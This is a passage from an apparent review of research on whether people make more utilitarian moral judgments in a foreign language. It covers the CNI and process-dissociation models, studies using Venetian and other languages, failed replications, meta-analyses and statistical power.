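One of the dilemmas draws on the case of Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014 and returned to the United States for treatment. In the dilemma, you run a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student who volunteers there has caught a contagious virus. The story has four versions. In two of them, you can stop the virus from spreading by giving her a drug, but she has a chronic condition that makes its side effects fatal. In the other two, she will die of the virus unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home,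 which may spread the virus. In each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and only gives people severe stomach cramps in the other.

The model assumes that people decide by consequences with probability C. If they don't, they decide by the norm with probability N. If they don't do that either, they choose inaction with probability I, whatever the story says. This gives the following chances of accepting the proposed act:

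| Proposed act | Norm | Better outcome | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug, deadly virus | Forbids it | Act | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Give the drug, virus causes cramps | Forbids it | Don't act | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Send her home, virus causes cramps | Requires it | Act | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Send her home, deadly virus | Requires it | Don't act | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

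The top row is the ordinary kind of dilemma, with the same structure as the footbridge. Subtracting the second row from the top one leaves C. Subtracting the fourth row from the third also leaves C, so the two differences should match, and a large mismatch suggests that the model doesn't describe people's answers well. Subtracting the second row from the fourth leaves (1 − C)N. Since C is already known, this gives N, and the second row then gives I. In practice, researchers use software to find the values of C, N and I that best fit all four rates at once.

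If C is 0.25, N is 0.40 and I is 0.50, the acceptance rates from top to bottom are 47.5, 22.5, 77.5 and 52.5 percent. If a foreign language lowered I to 0.40 and changed nothing else, all four rates would rise by 4.5 points. A study that used only the top row would report more utilitarian answers, even though people's concern for consequences and for norms had not changed.

Białek, Paruzel-Czachura and Gawronski (2019) applied the model to Polish speakers, who answered in Polish or in one of four foreign languages (English, German, Spanish or French). Nadarevic and colleagues report that this study also found no overall rise in utilitarian answers, and that sensitivity to consequences and to norms (N) were both lower in the foreign languages. The CNI model removes the main ambiguity in D. If D had fallen in the earlier experiments only because people were more willing to act in a foreign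 language, N should not have fallen here.

Conclusions about inaction itself are less certain. When American participants took the test twice, a month apart, their C and N scores were fairly stable, with correlations above 0.8, but the correlation for I was only 0.41. Gawronski and Ng attribute this partly to the lower internal consistency of the I measure. In *Consequences, Norms, or Willingness to Interfere*, Hennig and Hütter (2021) analysed the foreign-language effect with a revised model called proCNI, which also separates willingness to interfere from the two moral concerns.

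### A regional language learned at home

If a foreign language weakens people's concern for rules because it is less emotional, a language they learned from their parents shouldn't do the same. Italian regional languages are a good test of this. Many people in northeastern Italy grow up with both Italian and Venetian. They speak Venetian with family and friends, but schools, churches, public offices and the media use Italian.

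Miozzo and colleagues (2020) found that people chose to push the man off the footbridge more often in two regional languages, Venetian and Bergamasque, than in Italian. According to Peressotti and colleagues' account of the study, the regional languages did not arouse weaker emotion than Italian. People may choose to push for several reasons, so the results left open whether regional and foreign languages affect them in the same way. For instance, a foreign language might weaken concern for rules, while Venetian might strengthen concern for outcomes.

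Peressotti and colleagues used process dissociation to study 298 people who knew Italian and Venetian and 310 who knew Italian and English, randomly assigning the language of the dilemmas. The Venetian speakers listened to recordings, because Venetian is almost entirely oral, while the English speakers read the text. About 73 percent of the Venetian speakers had learned Venetian before they were five, while under 5 percent of the English speakers had learned English that early.

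| | U | D |
|---|---|---|
| Italian–English group, in Italian | 0.365 | 0.739 |
| Italian–English group, in English | 0.337 | 0.690 |
| Italian–Venetian group, in Italian | 0.361 | 0.766 |
| Italian–Venetian group, in Venetian | 0.331 | 0.701 |

The fall in D was statistically significant and about the same size in both groups. U also fell by a similar amount in each group, but it fell less than D and the change was not significant. As in the earlier experiments, language made no difference to how often people accepted harm on the incongruent dilemmas. The recordings probably don't explain the result, because people who heard the dilemmas in Italian scored similarly to those who read them in Italian.

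These results are hard to reconcile with the view that emotional distance alone explains the effect. Emotional distance could still explain the effect for English if Venetian weakened people's concern for rules in some other way. That is possible, but a single cause is a simpler explanation than two separate causes with nearly the same result.

Peressotti and colleagues suggest that people are less used to hearing about public morality in English or Venetian than in Italian. If using a language reminds people of the norms they associate with it, Italian should remind them of more of what they learned at school, in church and from the news. Geipel and colleagues similarly proposed that moral rules are less accessible in a foreign language, but they emphasised what adults tell small children, and in many of these families some of the adults would have said it in Venetian. The explanation by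 Peressotti and colleagues therefore needs a different account of where the rules come from.

The institutional version might also explain why Flexas and colleagues found no effect in early bilinguals who spoke Catalan and Spanish, since Catalan, unlike Venetian, is used in schools and public life. But none of these experiments measured which rules came to mind in which language. Alternatively, Venetian speakers may have taken the question less seriously because they found it odd to hear a recorded question about torture in a language they mostly use with relatives.

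### Less moral, or less careful?

When U and D both fall in a foreign language, there are at least two possible explanations. People may care less about morality in general, so that they mind less about killing the man and also less about letting the five die, which would be more worrying than a shift from one moral theory towards another. Nadarevic and colleagues point out that people who have trouble understanding the dilemmas might instead answer more randomly, which would also lower both scores.

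The two can closely resemble each other. A coin toss doesn't depend on whether a bomb contains explosives or paint, so if a share *g* of someone's answers is random, U shrinks to (1 − *g*) × U. D moves towards 0.5, which is how often a coin toss would reject the harm. If a quarter of the native-language group's answers in the invented example became random, R(con) would fall from 0.80 to 0.725 and R(inc) from 0.60 to 0.575, so U would be 0.15 and D would be 0.68. The invented foreign-language group had the same U and a D of 0.65.

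Guessing can also explain why these studies found no difference on the incongruent dilemmas. Participants in the study by Peressotti and colleagues accepted the harm in 48.8 percent of those dilemmas, so replacing some of their answers with coin tosses would hardly change that figure. They accepted the harm in only 15.9 percent of the congruent dilemmas, where the same coin tosses would raise acceptance noticeably.

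The supplement to *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* contains enough detail about the first two experiments for a rough test. The table compares how far the scores fell with how far they would have fallen if guessing were the only cause:

| | Fall in U | Fall in D |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, measured | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Experiment 1, with enough guessing to explain D | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Experiment 2, measured | 0.10 | 0.06 |
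| Experiment 2, with enough guessing to explain U | 0.10 | 0.06 |

These calculations are approximate because they use group averages, but guessing fits the second experiment almost perfectly and the first one badly. Other results from the two experiments are consistent with this. In the second, English speakers using Spanish did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test than those using English, averaging 2.25 against 3.08. The Spanish group also tended to have lower U scores if they rated their Spanish as poor. In the first, German speakers using English did slightly better on the test than those using German, and their U scores had no reliable relationship with proficiency.

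Guessing could explain the second experiment only if more than a quarter of the foreign-language answers were random, in addition to any guessing in the native language. Hayakawa's participants had to pass a reading question before starting and translate one of the dilemmas afterwards. They could also answer "I don't understand" to any dilemma, and did so less than 2 percent of the time. But it is easy to understand a story and still miss a detail. The two versions of the bomber story differ mostly in a couple of sentences, and a tired reader who overlooked the paint would get a lower U score without feeling confused.

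Kirova and colleagues looked at comprehension more directly, in Russian speakers who had learned English. Unlike the other studies with paired dilemmas, theirs found that people accepted more sacrificial harm in the foreign language. In the process dissociation analysis, this reflected less concern for rules (D), with no sign of greater concern for outcomes (U). But people who reported understanding the English dilemmas better scored higher on both U and D. Those who did better on an objective English test also had a higher U when answering in English.

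The simplest interpretation is that poor understanding explains much of the fall in U. That would be why U fell in only some of Hayakawa's experiments, since the groups probably differed in how well they understood the text. It would also mean that fluent speakers care about the five people on the track. Kirova and colleagues similarly conclude that a foreign language reduces concern for outcomes mainly in people with low proficiency.

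The fall in D is harder to dismiss as noise. Guessing alone would produce it in the Venetian group only if about one answer in six were random. That seems too many for people who mostly learned the language as small children and got 94 percent of the questions right on a grammar test. But comprehension may still contribute, because in both Venetian and English, people with lower test scores showed a larger fall in D. Hayakawa found no such relationship, perhaps because she relied on people's ratings of their own ability. Self-ratings didn't predict D in the study by Peressotti and colleagues either.

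Nadarevic and colleagues raise a more basic objection: a study can't explain the moral foreign-language effect if it didn't find one. A possible reply is that changes in U and D could have cancelled out, leaving the number of utilitarian answers the same even though moral concern had changed. The results from the Russian speakers help a little to answer the objection, because they showed both the usual effect and the fall in D. But nobody can calculate either score for the original footbridge experiments, because Costa and colleagues never asked their students whether they would push the man when it would do too little good.

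## Replications and failures to replicate

Nadarevic and colleagues registered the prediction that German speakers would show the moral foreign-language effect by giving more utilitarian answers in English. They included the footbridge dilemma and a terrorist dilemma, in which a negotiator can shoot one of six captured tourists so that the captors release the other five, because both had produced the effect before. After two studies, they concluded that the effect, if it exists, is quite small or very fragile and dependent on context.

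### German speakers judging in English

In the first study, 79 people at the University of Mannheim each judged 32 dilemmas: eight stories, each in the four versions that the CNI model requires. The researchers removed 15 people under rules they had registered. Eleven of them had spent more than ten months in an English-speaking country, and earlier work suggested that very fluent people show a smaller effect. That left 64 participants, fewer than the 80 the researchers had planned.

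In the footbridge dilemma, six of the 36 people judging in German (17 percent) accepted pushing the man, compared with one of the 28 judging in English (4 percent). This gap could easily be due to chance, but it was in the opposite direction to the one the foreign-language effect predicts, as were the gaps for six of the other seven dilemmas. When the researchers added back the people they had excluded for having lived abroad, the footbridge gap was still reversed and became statistically significant.

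Judging 32 similar stories might make people careless, so the second study gave each person only four. It ran online, and 673 people completed it. The researchers removed 168 of them, including 114 who missed an instruction placed in a long text to check whether they were paying attention. Of the remaining 505, only 124 saw the standard versions of the dilemmas, because the others saw the variants. These are the percentages who accepted the harmful act in the four dilemmas that both studies used:

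| Dilemma | Study 1, German | Study 1, English | Study 2, German | Study 2, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 17% | 4% | 19% | 24% |
| Terrorist | 47% | 32% | 39% | 35% |
| Contagious student | 28% | 14% | 19% | 22% |
| Torture | 56% | 71% | 54% | 72% |

Only the torture dilemma, in which a police officer can torture a man accused of kidnapping several children who will die of dehydration unless someone finds them, shows the expected pattern in both studies. The gap in the second study just reached significance (p = 0.049). That is weak evidence on its own, because testing four dilemmas gives nearly a one in five chance of at least one such result by luck. But the gap was about the same size in the first study, so it may be real. If so, the effect appeared in a dilemma where the researchers had no particular reason to expect it, but did not appear reliably in the two they had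 chosen for their track record.

The CNI estimates were also inconsistent. Across all the dilemmas, sensitivity to consequences was somewhat lower in English in the first study and significantly higher in English in the second, where the model fitted the answers poorly. Sensitivity to norms did not differ reliably in either study. For the footbridge dilemma alone, sensitivity to norms was 0.90 in English and 0.89 in German in the first study, and 0.78 in both languages in the second. Estimates for a single dilemma are imprecise, but these do not support the idea that people think of the rule against killing less readily in a foreign language.

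A comprehension test showed that participants understood the stories about equally well in both languages, but they were clearly better at German. On a vocabulary test that allows comparison between languages, the German groups averaged 90 and 89 in the two studies, and the English groups 73 and 81. The researchers therefore could not attribute the result to participants being equally proficient in both languages.

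Nadarevic and colleagues found one partial exception among other studies that used statistical models of this kind. In the first of Hennig and Hütter's two experiments, people using a foreign language were more willing to accept breaking a norm. But that result combined dilemmas in which the harm served the greater good with dilemmas in which it did not, so it may not show a rise in utilitarian answers.

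### A second chance to answer

*The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the results existed. The researchers recruited Americans who had grown up speaking only English and later learned Spanish, and randomly assigned each person to English or Spanish. Participants read a dilemma, gave the first answer that came to mind, and rated how certain they had felt, from 1 to 7. They then reread the dilemma, took as long as they liked, and gave a final answer and another certainty rating.

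The first study used 24 dilemmas, half of them personal, and had 150 participants after exclusions. Language made no detectable difference to their decisions. The odds of a utilitarian answer in Spanish were 0.98 times the odds in English (95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 1.38). There was also no sign that language mattered more for the personal dilemmas than for the impersonal ones. By comparison, Costa and colleagues reported a rise in utilitarian answers from 18 to 44 percent on the footbridge dilemma, which is an odds ratio of about 3.6.

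Other measures did differ between the languages. In Spanish, people took longer to give their first answers and averaged 16.6 seconds on the second reading, compared with 9.0 seconds in English. They felt less certain of their first answers, by about a third of a point, and less confident in their final ones (5.28 against 5.66). The odds of reversing a decision were 2.24 times as high in Spanish as in English.

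Hu and colleagues conclude that a foreign language mainly affects how people monitor their own reasoning, and only sometimes affects the verdict. They suggest that this explains why the moral foreign-language effect is so hard to detect reliably. The second study, with 121 people, gave this idea little support, although it is appealing because a person who feels unsure may reconsider and still give the same answer. The differences in certainty and confidence were small and not significant, and participants were about as likely to reverse their answers in one language as in the other. They were again slower in Spanish, taking 32 seconds over their first answers against 20 in English, but people can be expected to need more time in a language they know less well.

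In the second study, when people reread a dilemma in the same language moments later, they changed about 6 percent of their answers.

The second study also used the paired dilemmas of process dissociation. Concern for rules (D) was 0.05 lower in Spanish and concern for outcomes (U) was 0.03 lower, and neither difference was significant. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure to find the lower concern for rules that earlier studies had reported. But Peressotti and colleagues had found differences of the same size in their Italian–English group, which had 310 people and gave more precise estimates. It would be better to call this result inconclusive than a failed replication.

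### Fluency and immersion

Hu and colleagues' American participants had started Spanish at about seven and rated their Spanish at about 5.5 out of 7, whereas the students in the original experiments had started their foreign language later and were only moderately proficient. The Americans also had to pass a comprehension quiz in their assigned language before they could begin. The first study's analysis included 91 people who completed the task in English but only 59 who completed it in Spanish. If random assignment began with roughly equal groups, many people must have dropped out of the Spanish group, and they were probably the weaker readers. Hu and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their second study, where the Spanish group rated their Spanish higher than the English group rated theirs.

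Losing weaker readers would matter if the effect depends on limited fluency, as *Bilinguals on the footbridge* argues. The review covers 57 experiments from 11 articles. It converts participants' average self-rated proficiency to a scale from 0 to 100 and divides the experiments at 70. Below 70, about 85 percent of experiments with personal dilemmas and 90 percent of those with the footbridge dilemma found the effect. Above 70, about half of the experiments with personal dilemmas found it.

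Under the same conversion, the samples in both preregistered papers score above the cutoff. Hu and colleagues' first sample scores 76, and the English groups in the two German studies score 71 and 79, based on self-rated reading. Given the review's figures, nobody should have been confident of finding the effect in these samples.

The division at 70 is less solid than it looks, though. The review chose it partly because of the pattern in the results, so the same experiments cannot independently test it. The review also counts significant results, so a small study that missed a real effect weighs as much as a large study that found none. And the experiments are not very independent of one another, since many came from the same paper by Corey and colleagues. Two of those experiments found that less fluent people gave more utilitarian answers to the footbridge dilemma, and four found no such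 difference, although the pattern appeared when Corey and colleagues pooled all their data.

*Bilinguals on the footbridge* proposes four reasons why limited fluency might make people more willing to push the man. They may picture the scene less vividly, have more trouble holding back an action, feel less concern for others, or process numbers less well. The last reason is puzzling because, as the review notes, people are more willing to sacrifice one person when more lives are at stake. Someone who processes the number five less well should therefore have less reason to push.

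Hu and colleagues provide a better test of fluency, because they registered the prediction that greater fluency would reduce the effect. In their first study, fluency had no detectable influence on decisions in Spanish. In the second, people whose Spanish lagged further behind their English had lower D scores, as predicted. But their U scores also tended to be lower, so guessing could explain both results.

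Immersion may also weaken the effect, since living among speakers of a language may give it emotional associations that a classroom does not. Čavar and Tytus (2018) studied people who were highly proficient in their second language and well integrated into the culture around it, and found no effect. As Nadarevic and colleagues point out, the study had no control group. Without less immersed people answering the same dilemmas, we can't tell whether immersion removed the effect or the dilemmas would not have produced it in anyone. The first German study offers a little evidence on this question, since excluding people who had lived abroad for more than ten months did not bring the effect back.

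### Bilinguals since early childhood

The lack of a comparison group also limits the study by Flexas and colleagues. Their 52 participants were students in Mallorca who had learned Catalan first and Spanish before about the age of three. Each judged 16 dilemmas, eight in each language. Participants who read the personal version of a story in one language read the impersonal version in the other, so they never saw the same dilemma twice and couldn't simply repeat an earlier answer.

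The students gave utilitarian answers 46 percent of the time in both Catalan and Spanish. The odds ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.18, so a large effect is unlikely. They also found the dilemmas about equally arousing in both languages (7.28 in Catalan and 7.23 in Spanish on a nine-point scale). A personality questionnaire predicted their answers much better than language did. Students who scored higher on meanness, which includes lack of empathy and taking advantage of others, were more willing to sacrifice someone.

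This is what we would expect if a language has to be foreign to have an effect. But besides learning both languages early, these students use both in school, in the media and with friends, and about three quarters of the words in Catalan and Spanish are related. Early learning also doesn't always prevent a shift, since people who learned Venetian as small children chose to push the man more often in Venetian than in Italian.

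Flexas and colleagues say they predicted the lack of a difference, but they did not preregister the study. They collected the data in 2015 and 2016, and their reasons for the prediction include two studies from 2018 and 2020. They may well have expected the result all along, but they must have developed the published argument for it after collecting the data.

In one of those two studies, *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals*, Wong and Ng (2018) had instead expected that language would still influence early bilinguals, because most people use one of their languages more than the other. They tested 86 university students in Singapore who had begun learning both English and Mandarin before the age of three. Half read the dilemmas in English and half in Mandarin, and they rated their willingness to act from 1 to 7. A questionnaire about the students' language history, use, proficiency and attitudes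 measured how dominant each language was.

Average ratings did not differ between the languages. But the more dominant the test language was for a student, the more that student's ratings differed between personal acts, such as pushing a man, and impersonal acts, such as diverting a trolley.

Wong and Ng interpret this as a language effect that depends on dominance, and it somewhat resembles the original finding, in which a foreign language narrowed the gap between the footbridge and switch dilemmas. But less careful reading could also explain it, since random answers would bring the two ratings closer together. The researchers also used only the three pairs of stories, out of five, in which students had rated the personal act lower. That is reasonable for studying the contrast, but it makes an independent replication more important. Language did not change the difference between personal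 and impersonal dilemmas for the students in Mallorca, but that study is not such a replication, because the students were highly proficient in both languages and the difference in dominance may have been too small to matter.

### Listening and reading

Brouwer tested Dutch speakers of English in two studies that compared written and spoken dilemmas. In the first, published in 2019, people who listened to the dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers in English, whether the dilemmas were personal or impersonal, while people who read them showed no effect. In the second, from 2021, the effect appeared for personal dilemmas in both written and spoken form, according to *Bilinguals on the footbridge*. The second study therefore did not confirm that the effect requires listening or that it extends to impersonal dilemmas.

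Even the first result may have been due to fluency. Nadarevic and colleagues note that most people understand a foreign language less well when listening than when reading. The review classifies Brouwer's listeners as intermediate and the readers as highly proficient, because it uses listening ratings for one group and reading ratings for the other. It also mentions evidence that hearing a text rather than reading it reduces emotional responses in the native language but not in a foreign one. That would make the effect in listeners harder to explain, because if hearing a story in Dutch makes it less upsetting, the difference between responses in Dutch and English should shrink.

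Muda and colleagues (2020) concluded that the effect does not depend on whether people read or hear the dilemma. Nadarevic and colleagues cite this study against Brouwer's first finding, but they also list it among the studies that did not find the moral foreign-language effect. The two descriptions are compatible, since an effect can be equally weak for readers and listeners. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ, so researchers have to test the difference directly.

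### Similar languages and long questionnaires

German and English are closely related, which might explain the results from Mannheim. Dylman and Champoux-Larsson (2020) found that Swedish speakers showed the effect in French but not in English or Norwegian. They suggested that the effect requires a foreign language sufficiently unlike the native one, or that it requires one not picked up from emotionally rich sources such as television and songs. The Swedes also understood French less well than the other two languages, so fluency may again be the real cause.

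Similarity between languages cannot account for all the results. Geipel and colleagues found the effect on the footbridge dilemma in German speakers reading English, the same combination that showed no effect in Mannheim. Hu and colleagues did not find it with English and Spanish, the two languages with which Costa and colleagues got their most persuasive result. Nadarevic and colleagues also find it hard to see why similarity should change moral decisions if proficiency does not.

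Some studies may fail to find the foreign-language effect because people respond less emotionally after reading several dilemmas in a row. Participants in the original experiments read one or two, while those in studies that use process dissociation or the CNI model usually read 20 or more. Chan and colleagues (2016) gave Chinese speakers 39 dilemmas in Chinese or English and found no general effect, even in the 22 personal ones, but they did find it for the footbridge dilemma. This fits the explanation only if most participants read the footbridge dilemma early in the series. Otherwise, it suggests that something about the footbridge dilemma itself is responsible, in which case results from that dilemma are weak evidence about moral judgment in general.

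### Which conditions came first

Some of these conditions followed from the original theory. If a foreign language works by weakening emotion, the effect should be larger for personal dilemmas and smaller for people who are fluent or immersed. Costa and colleagues had already reported a smaller effect among their more proficient students. Hu and colleagues registered predictions about both personal dilemmas and fluency. They found no evidence for the first, and their only evidence for the second was the lower concern for rules among the less fluent participants in one of their two studies.

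Similarity between languages and the number of dilemmas have weaker support, because researchers proposed them to explain results they already had. There is nothing wrong with doing so, and Nadarevic and colleagues call the second idea speculative. But if people use all the conditions together, almost no negative result could count against the effect. People could say that the Germans spoke languages that were too similar, the Americans were too fluent, the Mallorcans had learned both languages too early, and the Chinese speakers had too many dilemmas to read.

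A fair test would fix the conditions in advance. Researchers could recruit people who learned an unrelated language in their teens and speak it moderately well, and give them only the footbridge dilemma. They could also give it to fluent speakers of the same two languages and predict a smaller effect. The preregistered studies from Mannheim and by Hu and colleagues did not do this, so they leave open whether the effect occurs under the conditions in which Costa and colleagues first reported it. But they do count against the broader claim that people are generally more utilitarian in a foreign language.

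## What the pooled studies say about the size of the effect

A meta-analysis estimates how large an effect is, which counting successes and failures can't do. It combines many experiments into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Four meta-analyses of the foreign-language effect appeared in 2021 and 2022. All four found that people give more utilitarian answers on average in a foreign language, but their results differ on which people and which dilemmas show the effect.

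### What each meta-analysis included

The earliest meta-analysis, *The foreign language effect on decision-making* by Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), included 17 studies with 47 experiments, 38 of them about moral decisions. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, pooled only experiments in which people chose between two answers, and found the effect in personal dilemmas. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* describes the effects in both meta-analyses as small to moderate.

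Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled 97 effects from 19 papers and 9,672 people. They used Hedges' g, a standardised effect size with a correction for small samples, and the overall figure was 0.23. Their separate results for yes-or-no answers and rating scales imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.29. The effect varied with the kind of case:

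| Kind of case | Number of effects | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dilemmas | 50 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| Impersonal dilemmas | 33 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Impersonal, yes-or-no answers only | 25 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.15 |
| Impersonal, rating scales only | 8 | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Everyday moral judgments | 13 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the result for impersonal dilemmas as no effect, although the interval just excludes zero. Rating scales may pick up changes of opinion too small to turn a no into a yes. But four of the eight effects in that row come from one paper by Woumans and colleagues, so the difference between rating scales and yes-or-no answers may not hold generally.

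*Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) covered 91 experiments from 15 articles. About a fifth of the experiments concerned risky choices instead of moral dilemmas. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't, so a rate of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. The odds of the utilitarian or unbiased answer were 1.34 times as high in the foreign language, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 1.6. Del Maschio and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between moral and risky choices, or between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

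These four sets of results are not independent. Ten of the eleven articles on moral dilemmas in the meta-analysis by Del Maschio and colleagues also appear in the one by Zhu and colleagues. Both groups also count some people more than once, which makes an average look more precise than it is. Del Maschio and colleagues report 13,886 participants, but that total counts 60 Dutch speakers as 360 people because each judged six dilemmas. Zhu and colleagues count the 725 people in the second experiment by Costa and colleagues twice, once as a whole sample and once split into groups of 328 and 397.

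### Some results seem to be the wrong way round

The data table in Del Maschio and colleagues' paper appears to contain a more serious mistake. For the larger footbridge experiment by Costa and colleagues, it lists 148 of 180 people (82 percent) as giving the utilitarian answer in their native language and 101 of 180 (56 percent) in the foreign one. Costa and colleagues reported 18 and 44 percent. The table apparently swaps the columns for pushing and refusing to push in all six rows from Costa and colleagues' paper.

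The mistake probably affected the result. Pooling the counts as printed gives an odds ratio of about 1.35, close to the published 1.34, and roughly reproduces the published difference between moral and risky choices. Correcting the six rows and leaving out the risky choices gives about 1.5 for moral dilemmas, or a g of about 0.22, almost the same as Zhu and colleagues' figure. But Del Maschio and colleagues say that none of their less precise experiments had null or reversed results, which doesn't fit this explanation. Two of the six rows would have been such experiments if they had entered the calculation backwards.

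Five of the six rows concern the footbridge dilemma, a personal dilemma, so entering them backwards would hide some of the effect in personal dilemmas. This may partly explain why Del Maschio and colleagues did not find the difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas that Zhu and colleagues found.

Zhu and colleagues seem to have made mistakes too, though with less effect on the average. Dylman and Champoux-Larsson found that Swedes chose to push more often in French, but Zhu and colleagues list the result with a minus sign. Muda and colleagues used ten incongruent dilemmas and ten congruent ones. For Muda and colleagues' study, Zhu and colleagues list two sets of ten, one "impersonal" with an effect of −0.07 and one "personal" with an effect of 0.90. Since language made no difference to answers on the incongruent dilemmas, the 0.90 probably comes from the congruent ones, where accepting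 harm is not a utilitarian answer.

### Disagreement about proficiency

Stankovic and colleagues found a weaker effect among people who rated themselves better readers of the foreign language. Neither Circi and colleagues nor Del Maschio and colleagues found that proficiency reliably influenced the effect.

But the estimate from Del Maschio and colleagues is too imprecise to rule out a large influence of proficiency. They converted proficiency to a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated that moving from the bottom to the top would lower the logarithm of the odds ratio by 0.69, with a standard error of 0.88. On that estimate, a sample 0.4 higher on the scale would have a log odds ratio about 0.28 lower, which is nearly enough to cancel the average effect of 0.29. The data are also consistent with proficiency having no influence, or with it increasing the effect.

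Both groups also had to use the average proficiency of each sample. If most samples mix weak and strong speakers, their averages will be similar even if proficiency matters a great deal for individuals. Del Maschio and colleagues add that most participants were late bilinguals of intermediate ability, and that nearly all studies relied on participants' ratings of their own proficiency.

For these reasons, the finding by Stankovic and colleagues seems more informative than the two null results, though it doesn't show why proficiency matters. They suggest it matters because better readers are more emotionally attached to the foreign language, not because they understand it better. Self-rated reading is a poor way to separate these explanations, because people who read a language well usually also understand it better. Later results from Kirova and colleagues on Russian speakers suggest that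 comprehension plays a larger role.

The meta-analyses also differ on whether the effect depends on how similar the native and foreign languages are. Circi and colleagues found that it does, but Zhu and colleagues found almost the same effect for languages from the same family (0.23) and from different families (0.21). The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.44. Language family is also a crude measure of similarity, because it groups Spanish with English just as it groups Swedish with Norwegian.

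### Missing studies

Publication bias occurs when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. A meta-analysis of the published studies will then overestimate the effect. Researchers can look for this bias with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some are missing.

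Del Maschio and colleagues included only articles from peer-reviewed journals. They describe their funnel plot as somewhat lopsided, with the largest effects in the least precise experiments. Egger's test, which checks for this kind of asymmetry, was not significant (p > 0.3), and they attribute the shape to real differences between the experiments. That is possible, but a non-significant test doesn't rule out missing studies, especially when the results vary this much.

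Zhu and colleagues included three Chinese master's theses, which are useful because a thesis doesn't need a journal to accept its results. The nine effects from these theses average 0.23, the same as the overall figure. However, two of the nine are above 1.1, and the other seven average slightly below zero.

Neither analysis includes the later preregistered work. Del Maschio and colleagues searched for articles up to May 2020, before the two German studies by Nadarevic and colleagues and the work of Hu and colleagues appeared. Adding those results would probably lower the averages, so the published figures are probably somewhat high.

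Gawronski and Ng are more sceptical. They cite a meta-analysis, apparently the one by Stankovic and colleagues, that found an effect only in personal dilemmas. They call that effect very small because it falls below 0.2, the usual benchmark for a small effect. This is hard to reconcile with *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, which describes the effect found by Stankovic and colleagues as small to moderate.

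Gawronski and Ng also pooled five studies that used the CNI model and found no significant influence of a foreign language on C, N or I (correlations of −0.06, −0.05 and 0.02). They conclude that the foreign-language effect is probably small and unreliable, and that opposing influences are probably not masking a larger one. But the interval for norms runs from −0.14 to 0.05, which includes the combined fall in concern for rules in Hayakawa's six experiments. That fall was a standardised effect of 0.24, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.12.

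### From effect sizes to rates

If 20 percent of people choose to push in their native language, a g of 0.23 means that about 27.5 percent would do so in a foreign language. Multiplying 0.23 by 1.81 gives an approximate log odds ratio of 0.42, and raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives an odds ratio of 1.52. A rate of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25, and multiplying those by 1.52 gives odds of 0.38 in the foreign language. Dividing 0.38 by 1.38 converts the odds back to a rate of about 27.5 percent.

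| Estimate | g | Odds ratio | Foreign-language rate, if the native rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, impersonal dilemmas | 0.11 | 1.22 | 23% |
| Del Maschio and colleagues, as published | 0.16 | 1.34 | 25% |
| Zhu and colleagues, everything | 0.23 | 1.52 | 27.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, personal dilemmas | 0.32 | 1.79 | 31% |
| Geipel and colleagues, footbridge dilemma | 0.52 | 2.57 | 39% |

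An effect below the benchmark of 0.2 would put the foreign-language rate below about 26 percent. So an effect that Gawronski and Ng call very small could still mean that one person in 20 changes their answer.

These averages are a poor guide to the result of any one experiment. Del Maschio and colleagues estimated that nearly three quarters of the variation in results between experiments reflected real differences, and the rest was chance. Their prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a comparable new study should fall 95 percent of the time, runs from an odds ratio of 0.29 to 6.11. If the rate in the native language is 20 percent, that range corresponds to a rate of 7 to 60 percent in the foreign language.

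Only about two thirds of the effects predicted by this interval are in the expected direction, so Del Maschio and colleagues are too optimistic in expecting the great majority of similar studies to find the effect. They rely on most of the interval lying above 1, but an ordinary scale exaggerates that share. Odds ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally large effects in opposite directions, yet on an ordinary scale 2 is twice as far from 1 as 0.5 is. The two-thirds figure comes from a logarithmic scale, which treats them equally.

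### How many people a study needs

The power of a study is its chance of finding a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For a single yes-or-no dilemma, with different people in each language, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two languages, and 7.85 comes from the usual significance threshold and the target of 80 percent power.

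| Rise in utilitarian answers | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 18% to 44% (second experiment by Costa and colleagues) | 46 |
| 20% to 33% (their first experiment) | 177 |
| 20% to 31% (personal dilemmas, Zhu and colleagues) | about 240 |
| 20% to 27.5% (everything, Zhu and colleagues) | about 500 |
| 20% to 25% (Del Maschio and colleagues) | about 1,100 |

Many of the null results on the footbridge dilemma are therefore very weak evidence against an effect. Čavar and Tytus tested 30 people in each language. Del Maschio and colleagues report that five chose to push in Croatian and seven in German, or 17 and 23 percent. The difference is not significant, but it is close to what the pooled estimates predict. If the true rates were 20 and 31 percent, a study of this size would find a significant effect only about one time in six.

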